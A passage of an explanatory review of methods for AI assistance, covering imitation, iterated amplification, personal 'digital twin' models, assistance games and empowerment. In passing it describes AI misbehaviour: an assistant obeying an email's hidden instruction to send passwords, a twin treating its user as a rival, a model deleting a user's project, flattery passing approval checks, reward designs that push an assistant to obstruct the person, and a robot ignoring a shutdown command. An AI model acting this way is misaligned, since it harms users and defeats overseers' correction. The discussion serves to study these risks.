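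The results differed when the researchers trained each model to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's. The trait grew reliably when each round of training continued from the previous model, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

This is moderately good news for iterated amplification, because imitating answers doesn't seem to magnify a model's traits by itself. But Roe and colleagues measured traits, not the accuracy of chained answers, and no person in their experiment split questions or caught mistakes. Christiano and colleagues also kept training one model throughout, and they suspected that many real applications would train it on a reward learned from the person working with copies of the model. Continued training and a learned reward both bring the scheme closer to the conditions under which traits grew.

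In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano also suggests that when a learner lacks the person's abilities, like the robot too slow to stack blocks, the person should avoid doing things the learner can't copy. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. A learner rewarded for seeming human may lose points chasing stars, so the player should find out what distinguishes them from the learner and stop collecting stars. Christiano expects such adjustments to take less human effort as learners improve, since a better learner can find human-like ways to do new tasks by itself.

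### How much help to imagine

Iterated amplification specifies exactly what help the person gets. A looser proposal is to ask a language model directly what the user would have produced with more resources. Its advocates call this system an amplifier, as opposed to an assistant with its own character. They arrange the possible resources as a ladder, which can be illustrated with someone who wants to write fiction.

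At the lowest level, the model predicts the short story that the user would write alone in a few hours. The result is amateur work, but it saves the user an afternoon. A researcher can also test the prediction directly by having the user write the story first and comparing it with the model's version.

The next step is to predict what the user would write given a year. The story might become a good novel, which would be far more useful. Someone could in principle test this prediction, but the year would change the user, who might read other novelists, lose interest in the plot or decide to write something else. For some tasks, such as writing an email to a manager, the question hardly makes sense. It is hard to imagine what kind of person would spend a year on that email, and what they wrote might be very strange.

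Iterated amplification gives a more precise meaning to predicting what a person would do with more time. It replaces a single year with many short sessions, in which copies of the user leave work for one another. But a copy that starts each session without memories of the earlier ones isn't in the same position as a novelist who has spent a year on a book, so the more precise question may have a different answer from the original one.

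The third rung adds money, which the user can spend on editors, researchers or a ghostwriter. Professionals can do things the user couldn't learn in a year. However, the right prediction then depends on whom the user hires, and those people have aims of their own. Some would pad their bills and a few would lie, and an accurate model would have to predict this too.

On the top rung, an imaginary assistant does all the work for free. This is the most convenient arrangement, since the user only has to state a wish, and it is also how an ordinary chatbot works. The other rungs involve the user or people the user might really hire, but the assistant doesn't correspond to any real person. Facts about people therefore can't settle how it would behave if someone provoked it or offered it power.

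Each higher rung is more useful because the imagined work draws on more time and skill than the user has, but it is less well defined because someone has to fill in more details that the user's past behaviour doesn't determine. The argument that copies are safe depends on the lower rungs. The advocates also guess that a model with a vaguer starting point will begin to exploit flaws in its reward after less reinforcement learning, though they offer no experiment.

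Developers have something to work from even at the top rung of the ladder, because they can write down how the assistant should behave. Anthropic does this at length in its constitution. Neither a written standard nor a user's past behaviour can cover every case, but a developer can at least discuss the standard and change it.

The lower rungs are also harder to reach in practice than they look. One advocate tried the method by prompting an assistant model to act as a plain text predictor and giving it old essays and a list of points. The drafts were closer to the writer's style than an assistant's usual prose and saved time, but they needed a lot of editing, and the writer wrote some parts from scratch. A sceptic asked whether the model had really gone back to predicting text or was still an assistant imitating a text predictor.

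### A model for each person

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026) proposes that each person should have a language model that copies their personality, values and preferences. Branwen, an essayist who has experimented with language models for years, finds that chatbots give him little help with his writing. They don't sound like him, they seldom ask him anything, and an hour spent correcting them leaves the model unchanged.

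Developers would start with a model that has learned from very varied text and has not settled into an assistant's character. They would train it on everything available about its principal, such as emails, chat logs and earlier sessions. They would then keep training it as new text arrived, a technique called dynamic evaluation. Corrections would change the model itself, so the principal should never have to repeat one.

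Branwen suggests training several versions of the model and having it ask the principal a question when they disagree, which would signal uncertainty. The cautious copy that Cohen and colleagues proposed also asks for help when its hypotheses about the person disagree. Branwen's model would go further and look for the most informative questions, even when no task required an answer. He expects the principal to face many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. He draws some confidence from guarantees for DAgger, an imitation method in which a person corrects the learner as it works.

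All this depends on the model having reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. A LessWrong commenter on *Guardian Angels* pointed out that a principal who can't rely on the model's confidence has to check every important action, and so saves little time.

### Merging the principal and the agent

Branwen claims that his proposal "weakly solves" the principal-agent problem. In economics, this is the problem of getting an agent, such as an employee or a lawyer, to act in the interests of the principal, the person they work for. The agent may want something different, and the principal often can't see what the agent knows or does.

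Branwen thinks commercial chatbots have built-in conflicts of interest. Their makers profit from subscriptions and advertising, and stand to profit even more by replacing the users, whose slowness holds the machines back. A model with its principal's values would have no separate interest to pursue. It may still not know what the principal wants, but asking questions would help with that.

He argues that one person's model avoids several of the hardest parts of AI alignment, though he doesn't think this solves the problem in general. Its developers don't have to decide which values are right when people disagree, because they can leave that to the principal. They also don't have to keep its values fixed forever, as long as the values drift too slowly to matter within one human lifetime.

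Branwen also speculates that copying a specific person would make a model more secure. A general assistant has to be ready to serve anyone, so it may obey an instruction hidden in an email to send its user's passwords to a stranger. A model that could identify the user it was copying would respond as that user would, by treating the email as suspicious. One LessWrong reader replied that attackers would adapt by posing as sources of information about the model's own personality, which such a model might be especially likely to accept.

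The main difficulty is that many human preferences refer to the person who has them. People want to keep their own jobs, be admired by their friends, and have money in their own accounts. In a copy of the person, these preferences may end up referring to the copy. In the same LessWrong discussion, a reader raises this objection, imagining the digital twin treating its original as a rival. In Hacker News' discussion of *Guardian Angels*, another reader joked that his twin would decide he was an inefficient version of itself who used too many of its tokens.

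Recordings of a principal's past emails can't show whether a model has learned "I protect my interests" or "I protect this particular person's interests." The principal wrote every one of those emails and also owned the interests involved, so both rules predict the same emails. Their predictions differ only once a machine does the writing. The principal could explain which rule they meant, but a model that had already learned the wrong one might have no reason to ask.

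This objection is strongest against copying a whole personality. The reader who raised it accepted that a model could adopt the user's values, as long as it pursued them on the user's behalf. Another reader suggested limiting each copy's authority, as a limited power of attorney does. A copy made for shopping, for example, couldn't sign a legal settlement. This would limit the damage a disloyal copy could do, though it wouldn't make the copy loyal.

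### Branwen's three principles

Branwen sets out three principles that such a system must not compromise. The first is enhancement, which means that the model should extend what its principal can do and should not stand in for them for somebody else's benefit. His target is a hundredfold increase in output. He finishes fewer than one good piece of writing a month, so this would mean up to three a day, with about 160 minutes to read, criticise and check each one.

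Mental sovereignty, the second, means that nothing should steer the principal unless the steering derives from the principal. Branwen accepts that company rules and written constitutions may be appropriate in widely used superintelligent systems, but he doesn't want them inside a personal model. If the principal is rude or heretical, the model should be able to be so too. This may harm other people. A Hacker News reader asked what would happen if someone trained a model to copy a successful scammer, and nothing in this principle would prevent that.

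His third principle is self-actualisation, meaning that the model should help the principal develop their ideals and personality. In return, the principal has to become someone worth copying, because a model of someone with vague, average preferences would produce vague, average work.

The last two principles conflict more than Branwen acknowledges. Helping people develop usually means influencing them. One LessWrong reader gave the example of a person who is starting to doubt their faith or thinking of ending a marriage. They might want help to stay committed at one time and to leave at another. A model that trains continually on what its principal says will tend to support whichever wish the principal expressed most recently. If it proposes a third course that the principal finds more meaningful, it is hard to say whether the new direction came from the principal.

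Several readers wanted a personal model that would challenge them. One called it a "guardian devil" that would argue against its principal's plans. Branwen's principles could allow this if the principal asked for it, but people often can't describe their own blind spots, and an accurate copy is likely to share them.

### What "better" adds to the prediction

Branwen wants the principal to look at the model's work and think "that is what I would have said—but better." A prediction objective rewards the model for matching what the principal would have said, but penalises it for improving on that.

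Suppose a columnist opens eight columns in ten with a joke, but on reflection prefers the two without one. The best possible predictor gives the joke a probability of 80% and has an average loss of 0.50 per column. A model that leaves the joke out 95% of the time writes more of the openings the columnist prefers, but its average loss is 2.41, which makes it a much worse copy by the measure used in behavioural cloning.

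The same difficulty affects the prototype Branwen describes, a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters trained on about a gigabyte of his own text. He plans to tune it by how well it predicts writing held back from training, such as his recent comments. This would test whether the model had learned to write like him, but not whether it could improve on him. A model that corrected a weak argument in one of those comments would score worse for doing so.

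Any improvement has to come from somewhere else, and Branwen suggests two sources. The model could do more work than he would, by drafting, criticising and revising many times. "Better" would then mean what he would write with more patience, which puts his proposal on the second rung of the amplifier ladder. Developers could also train the model on answers he had accepted or edited, in which case "better" would mean whatever he approved of.

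A person may want a piece of writing that he wouldn't have produced even with more time. Branwen hopes that his model will write things he would never have written. His example is an explanation of reinforcement learning for children. He had the idea but not the patience to carry it out, and an ordinary chatbot wrote it. His approval of the finished piece is good evidence that he wanted it, but it doesn't show that he would have written it, even with a free year.

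Branwen treats the principal as the only judge whose opinion counts. No public test can measure how well a model understands one person, so he proposes tracking how often the principal endorses its work and how much they edit it. This fits his principle of mental sovereignty, but it has the weaknesses of any approval score. A principal can approve a flattering draft or a confidently stated mistake, and can reject a correct argument because it is unfamiliar. In the LessWrong discussion, someone who had tried to train language models to match his own behaviour reported that the results were extremely biased. He thought there was no way to distinguish a model that shared his goals from one that merely flattered him.

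He also described a model that deletes a project from its user's computer because it predicts, perhaps correctly, that the user would never have finished it, even though the user still wanted to keep it. In a similar case, a gambler's model has to choose between finding her better odds and helping her stop. Either could count as a better version of what she would have done.

Another reader argued that the phrase "with higher quality" in Branwen's summary hides nearly all of the alignment problem. If developers could make an accurate model of a person smarter while keeping it loyal to the original and not distorting its values, they would already have solved most of the problem.

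The strength of this objection depends on how much better the model is supposed to be. If it only spends a few more hours polishing an essay, its principal can read the result and see what changed. Branwen chose a hundredfold increase partly because he thinks a person could still check that much work, and he doesn't claim that his method would let anyone oversee millions of superintelligent systems. The objection is much stronger against a model that reasons in ways its principal can't follow, because developers would then learn very little from the principal's approval.

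The proposal has little evidence so far. Branwen rates his confidence in it as only "possible", and he describes his prototype as an exploration and gives no results from it. One LessWrong reader who has spent several years trying to use language models for thinking said he had the most success when he got them to imitate him and other people. His experience supports the idea that imitation can be useful, but not the larger claims about trust and security.

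*Screencasts could be scalable data evals for single user* describes a way to test personal models for people who haven't written millions of words. Its author records his screen as he works and browses. A test might show the model ten posts from an unseen browsing session and ask which ones he opened. When he described the plan, he had recorded about eight hours and had no results. The test would measure how well a model predicts a person's habits, including opening posts he later wished he hadn't.

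Other designers start from the person's considered judgement but don't require the machine to resemble the person. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes tools to help people make decisions they would endorse. One is a recommendation system that developers would train to serve people's long-term values instead of their short-term attention. Such a system could recommend an article its user would never have found, and this would not be an error because the system isn't meant to imitate the user.

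One reader of Branwen's essay reached a similar conclusion. He liked the idea of personal models but thought "a simple imitation objective cuts against amplification", because people and machines are good at different things. He would leave new situations and the choice of direction to the person, and give the model the work it can do quickly. He also pointed to research on assistance games.

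## Inferring the person's goal and helping with it

The robot that takes the free end of the table succeeds because it acts on the user's goal, which its designers gave it. Usually a machine has to infer the goal from what a person says and does while the person is still working. The standard mathematical model of this is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

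### The rules of the game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the model that most later work uses. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes someone, assumes that they act well, and looks for a goal, expressed as a reward function, that would explain their actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with building a helper this way. A robot that observes someone's mornings can learn that coffee is rewarding, but if it adopts that reward as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Also, someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible is a poor teacher, because they never show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate.

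Their game has these parts:

- a set of world states, S
- a set of actions for the person and a separate set for the robot
- a rule T(s′ | s, a of the person, a of the robot) that gives the probability of each next state
- a set Θ of possible goals, and a reward R(s, a of the person, a of the robot; θ) that depends on the true goal θ
- a probability distribution over starting states and goals, which both players know
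- a discount γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

At the start, only the person learns θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose actions and see what the other chose. Both receive the same reward, and the best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of that reward.

This reward has no separate term for teaching or learning, but both happen because a robot that knows the goal can earn more for the pair. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the robot can act optimally knowing only the current state and the probability of each possible goal, so it doesn't need to store the full history. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, though it is still hard.

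In the paper's example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while a person ignoring the robot would do this only when θ is exactly 0.5.

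A person who knows that a robot is learning from her may therefore act differently from an expert working alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstration also visited other good areas. The robot earned more reward after the teaching demonstration.

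### Acting, waiting and asking

A small invented example shows how an assistant can choose what to do when it is unsure of the goal. The user and the robot have just put down the table. The user wants it either for a dinner or as a workbench, and the robot starts with a probability of 60% for dinner and 40% for workbench. The user then picks up a large cloth. Someone planning a dinner would do this 80% of the time, and someone setting up a workbench would do it 30% of the time, to protect the surface. Bayes' rule gives

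P(dinner | cloth) = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

The right help is worth 10, and the wrong help is worth −20 because the user has to stop and undo it. If the robot waits, it will learn the goal from the user's next action, but help that late is worth only 6. Asking a question subtracts 3 because it interrupts the user.

| Robot's choice | If dinner (80%) | If workbench (20%) | Expected reward |
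|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the chairs | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Fetch the toolbox | −20 | 10 | −14 |
| Wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, then fetch | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fetch another cloth, as the user did | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot should ask, even though it is 80% sure. One time in five, a truthful answer turns a loss of 20 into a gain of 10, so the answer adds 0.2 × (10 + 20) = 6 compared with fetching the chairs at once. This is more than the loss from interrupting the user with a question. If having to put the wrong chairs back meant a loss of only 2, the answer would add 2.4, and the robot should fetch the chairs without asking. If the user were on the phone and a question meant a loss of 5, the robot should wait.

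The robot's best action is never the one the user just took. The user already has a cloth, so a second one adds nothing. The robot may also have different abilities, like the one that makes ninety staples at a time. And unlike the user, it doesn't know the goal. People working alone don't need to ask themselves what they want, so a robot that copies recordings of them won't learn to ask.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to assistants based on language models. Its system, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might mean and score how well each one fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, estimates how much the answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking.

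One test involved household tasks, such as making an omelette, for a user with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked.

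In a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked users fewer questions when they could correct a wrong answer afterwards, while the other methods asked more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions when they had more time to reason, apparently because they used it to improve their answers. All these tests used simulated users, and REVOIR looks only one question ahead.

An assistant that observes someone continuously also has to decide when it knows enough to help. *MindZero* (2026), which tests a helper in a block-assembly task, notes that inferring the goal late leaves little time to help, but an early mistake can seriously hinder the task because the helper works towards the wrong goal before changing course.

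### Building a house from a hidden plan

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in very simple settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. The Minecraft game that Laidlaw and colleagues built has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The goal is a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. A correct change to the grid earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, whichever player makes it. During training, the program picks the house and shows the plan only to a simulated person, so it can score the assistant exactly even though the assistant never sees the plan.

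The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. The score also depended on the simulated person's actions, so it was hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had helped.

AssistanceZero, their alternative, separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. In an assistance game, the assistant knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next, so the new algorithm trains a neural network to predict both. The network has four outputs:

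- the actions most worth considering
- the total reward still to come
- the probability of each kind of block at each position in the plan
- the person's next action

To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures. In each one, it tries an action, draws a likely response from its forecast of the person, and scores the result using its current guesses about the person's plan. If it assigns a 90% probability to the plan having a stone block at some position, placing one there is worth about 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. At 40%, the same action is worth about −0.2 points, so the assistant does better to dig a foundation or wait until the person has built more. Training then makes the network more likely to choose the actions that scored well in the simulations.

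The trained assistant does several things that nobody programmed. When a person outlines a foundation, the assistant digs out the rest. Once, it built the walls too high, then removed the other extra blocks after the person broke one.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this assistant with the two imitators described earlier, one that predicts the builder and one that copies an expert helper.

| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of house built by assistant | Real players' rating out of 5 |
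|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2% | – |
| Copies an expert helper | 241 | 3% | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% | 3.1 |
| Human expert | – | – | 4.0 |

The simulated person finished about nine-tenths of the house in every case, so AssistanceZero reduced the person's building work by 27% without leaving more of the house unfinished.

The ratings come from 16 people who each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone and with each of the three rated assistants, in random order and without knowing which assistant was which. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections, and they said the copy of the helper was not useful at all.

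The results with real players are better evidence than the simulated comparison, because AssistanceZero had trained with the same simulated person used in that comparison. Even so, the copy of the helper was a weak rival because it had only nine recordings to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to get the most from them.

The study also didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from raters' preferences. In Minecraft, the raters would have had to judge single actions, such as whether the assistant should step left or up. So the study doesn't show how AssistanceZero would compare with the strongest methods now in use. The task also suits the theory unusually well, because the player's goal is a complete plan that doesn't change.

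### Imitation as a forecast

AssistanceZero still relies on imitation, because it needs a model of how people act for its training partner and for its forecasts during search. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such models. Two of them, which simply maximised the reward, built much faster than real players and were bad at predicting what those players would do. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst.

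Models trained by behavioural cloning predicted individual actions best, but small errors built up over a long session. After 20 minutes the best clones had finished 71% of the house, compared with 95% for real players. The best assistants came from combining a clone with search, so that the simulated person acted like a human but also made progress. The combined model finished 91% of the house and predicted actions almost as well as the clone alone.

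The assistant that predicts the builder's actions learned from episodes generated by the same clone. Acting out its predictions saved the simulated person 5 actions. AssistanceZero, whose simulated partner was built on that clone, saved 66. The recordings of people were useful in both cases, but they helped far more when the assistant used them to anticipate the person than when it used them to choose its own actions.

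In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) found that an accurate forecast also matters for chatbots. They used reinforcement learning to train small language models in conversations with a simulated user whose goal was hidden from the assistant. AI judges that were given the goal scored the conversations. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying assistance games to language models in a similar way. They argue that this reduces the incentive to deceive, because an assistant that fools the simulated user still gets a low score from a judge that was given the task.

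Suh and colleagues trained assistants with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another was a model fine-tuned on what real users wrote to chatbots. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original assistant, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned model won 58%.

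Role-played users tend to be too cooperative and write unusually clear messages, so an assistant can do well with them and still be unprepared for real people. On a separate benchmark, the advantage of realistic users was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. This makes sense if the forecast mostly helps an assistant work out what someone wants, since mathematics and coding tasks more often have a definite answer.

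### Rewarding the assistant for its own work

While trying to fix PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues also rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, which made the score less noisy. Together with an extra training signal for placing correct blocks, this raised the share of the house that the assistant built to 7%. But they warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions "could be dangerous", because the assistant may learn to stop the person from acting so it can take those actions itself.

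Suppose a house needs 200 blocks. With the shared reward, the pair earns 200 points however they divide the work, so the assistant gains nothing by placing a block that the person was about to place. If only its own blocks count, the assistant earns 100 points when they share the work equally and 200 when it places them all, so it could increase its score by getting in the person's way.

A company selling a coding assistant might easily make this mistake by measuring how many lines the assistant writes, or the share of tasks it completes alone. Both measures count only the assistant's actions.

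The shared reward removes the incentive to get in the person's way, but it doesn't reward keeping the person involved. It gives the same 200 points if the assistant builds the whole house while the person watches, and discounting favours this if the assistant is faster. A person who enjoys building would be worse off unless the reward counted that enjoyment.

### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

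Two theoretical papers from 2026 examine when a computer can solve an assistance game in reasonable time. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then learn what reward they earned.

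At first the person and the assistant have no common language. Putting a cup on the counter might mean "make tea" or "wash this", and the assistant can learn which response the person wanted only from the rewards. The person also has to weigh the action that is most useful in itself against the one the assistant will understand.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by "assistance regret", which compares the pair's total reward over T rounds with that of the best fixed pair of policies:

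regret = α × (best possible total) − (actual total)

They give learning algorithms for both players that work with α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The regret grows no faster than roughly T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. In the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed policies would have earned. If the two players agree in advance on how to translate sequences of the person's actions into policies for the assistant, the regret grows only about as fast as the square root of T.

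The problem is difficult because there are so many possible policies. With only ten preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a 63% share in every game unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large class of problems believed to be hard. This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular game may be much easier.

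The proof of the guarantee also assumes that the person follows a learning algorithm that seldom changes its policy, which gives the assistant time to catch up. Real people may not be so steady. The person's preferences can change from round to round, but not in response to what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that learning runs into fundamental limits when preferences do respond in this way. This restriction excludes many real cases, such as someone who comes to prefer thrillers because their assistant keeps recommending them.

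### Steering the robot with one action

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) ask whether a person can always redirect a robot that starts with a mistaken belief. They call a robot "corrigible" if the person can steer it to any goal, whatever it initially believes.

In one example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot assigns the wide shape a probability of only 20%, but the person wants it and puts a block at the side.

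A literal robot assumes that the person simply does whatever advances the goal. Someone who wants the wide shape would always choose the side, and someone who wants the tall one would choose it half the time. The robot's new probability for the wide shape is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting its block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape. The person can't get the wide shape whatever they do. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below one third, and assuming the person is more rational doesn't help.

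A pragmatic robot assumes instead that the person chooses actions with a literal robot's response in mind. A person who wants the tall shape does best to put a block on top, because a literal robot can then be certain of the goal. The pragmatic robot therefore infers that a block at the side means the wide shape, and completes it. Signalling the tall shape takes no extra work, because that shape needs a block on top anyway.

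Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signalling action and signalling never reduces the person's reward. A computer can check these conditions quickly. In the office-supplies game, by contrast, the person sometimes gives up a little reward to signal.

The proof works only if the person is almost perfectly rational. If the imagined literal robot never made mistakes, someone who wanted the wide shape would fail with either action and have no reason to prefer the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore suppose that the robot occasionally errs, which makes the side slightly better. When errors are rare, this advantage is so small that only an extremely rational person would reliably act on it. The researchers tested the method on the block example by calculation, not with real people.

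### Confident help towards the wrong goal

All these methods interpret a person's actions through a model of how people behave. If the model is wrong, the assistant can confidently infer a goal the person doesn't have. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) raised this problem for robots that expect people to teach them.

In one example, a robot sees someone walk on the pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, an ordinary walker is equally likely to use either surface, but a person trying to teach the robot would walk on the grass to show that it's allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden. A literal robot, which assumes the person is an ordinary walker, would be only two-thirds sure if it started with even odds.

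Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that mistakes an ordinary person for a teacher never does better than one that makes the opposite mistake. They also analysed data from 60 people who had demonstrated which coloured tiles were safe to cross. Even when people were trying to teach, a robot that assumed they weren't inferred the rules at least as well as one that assumed they were, probably because some people teach more than others.

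Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots respond more strongly to what people do, and so give them more control, even if the model of the person is inaccurate. Their own block example shows that this stronger response can also lead to more mistakes. Suppose 80% of people want the tall shape. With people who don't try to signal, the literal robot is right 80% of the time, since it always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot is right only 60% of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. With people who do signal, the pragmatic robot is always right and the literal robot is still right 80% of the time.

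On these numbers, the pragmatic robot is the better choice if more than half of its users signal deliberately. It also has an advantage the average doesn't show, because a user who learns how it interprets actions can get either shape. Experience doesn't help a user who wants the wide shape from the literal robot. So the reply is strongest when the same person uses the robot every day and weakest when each user is new to it.

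Other mistakes in the model of the person can be worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a short-sighted person who goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A robot that assumes they can see both concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong model of the person did much more damage than the person's irrationality.

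A robot can also be wrong about what options the person had. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), someone picks peanuts in a supermarket that doesn't have their favourite snack. If the robot thinks the favourite was available, it will wrongly infer that they like peanuts more. In the most extreme cases, this kind of mistake leads the robot to pursue the opposite of the person's true goal.

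Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the model needs to be. In the worst case, they prove, an arbitrarily small error in it can lead to a very large error about the goal. But this proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the robot happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, they show that

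average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × D(person ‖ model)

Here D is the KL divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets, and c measures how strongly the condition holds. Roughly, the condition requires that someone who comes to like chocolate more never switches from chocolate to vanilla. The condition held for many common biases in the experiments, but it failed in a simple navigation task.

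Behavioural cloning reduces this same divergence, so a better imitation of the person lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred goal, though any given improvement may not reduce the error itself. Milli and Dragan found that a model that predicted people better could still lead the robot to infer their goals less accurately.

Corrections are another defence, because a person can respond to a mistake that the model failed to anticipate. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant helped real players even though its model of people came from very few recordings, and when a player broke a misplaced block, the assistant gained new evidence. Corrections work when mistakes are visible and easy to undo, so they would not have helped much if the assistant had been deleting files.

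Corrections also fail if the true goal is missing from the robot's list. Suppose the user with the cloth is wrapping the table to sell it. A robot that considers only dinner and workbench will divide all its probability between them, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a goal's probability from zero. If the user takes the chairs back, the robot may become more confident about the workbench. REVOIR reduces this risk by having a language model suggest new goals during the conversation, but the model may not suggest the right one.

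The same problem can affect a command to shut down. In an assistance game, a robot has a reason to obey such a command because it is evidence that stopping would serve the person's goal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function leads the robot to treat the command as uninformative and carry on. Carey argues for systems that would still obey if most of their programming were wrong, for example because one small, carefully checked part enforces shutdown. He also finds that simple ways of adding such a guarantee have problems.

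*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. An assistance game allows for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but assumes that they have one. If some of a person's values can't be compared on a single scale, there may be no correct θ for the robot to find, however long it refines its estimate. This matters little when the goal is a house with a blueprint, but much more when someone is choosing between a career and caring for a parent.

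## Increasing the person's control without guessing the goal

A robot that can't tell what its user wants a table for can still clear the floor, so that the user can carry the table to any part of the house. Some researchers would train assistants entirely to help like this, by trying to widen the range of outcomes the person can bring about and letting the person choose among them. Such an assistant doesn't rely on a list of possible goals, which might omit the right one.

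### Measuring control in bits

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called empowerment. They treated the world as a communication channel, in which an agent's actions are the message sent and the later state of the world is the message received. The agent has a lot of control if someone who saw only the result could work out a lot about the actions. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied the measure to assistance and wrote it as

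empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the current state, A is a sequence of the person's actions and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, which makes this the capacity of the channel. I is the mutual information:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before anyone knows the actions, and the second is how uncertain it remains once they are known.

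Suppose a house has eight rooms and a person can get into two of them. If they are equally likely to choose either, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about where they will end up. Seeing the choice removes that uncertainty, so the person has 1 bit of control. If an assistant unlocks the other six rooms, this rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the assistant doesn't need to know which room the person wants.

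A wide range of possible outcomes doesn't by itself give a person control. A faulty lift that stops at random at one of eight floors could take someone to any of them, whichever button they press. The uncertainty about the floor is 3 bits both before and after they press a button, so they have no control over where they end up.

Because the definition takes a maximum, it measures what the person could do. Researchers also use a version called effective empowerment, which is the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour. If someone uses only the kitchen and the study, equally often, their effective empowerment is 1 bit. Unlocking six more rooms that they never use raises their empowerment from 1 bit to 3 bits but leaves their effective empowerment unchanged.

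### From opening doors to learning what matters

Du and colleagues illustrate their method with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person is heading for C, but a robot that infers goals might wrongly guess B and open only that door. A robot that increases empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person can't fit through, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

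One experiment compared the two approaches in a simulated grid where heavy blocks surrounded a person on all four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see where the person wanted to go. It estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states.

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
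|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
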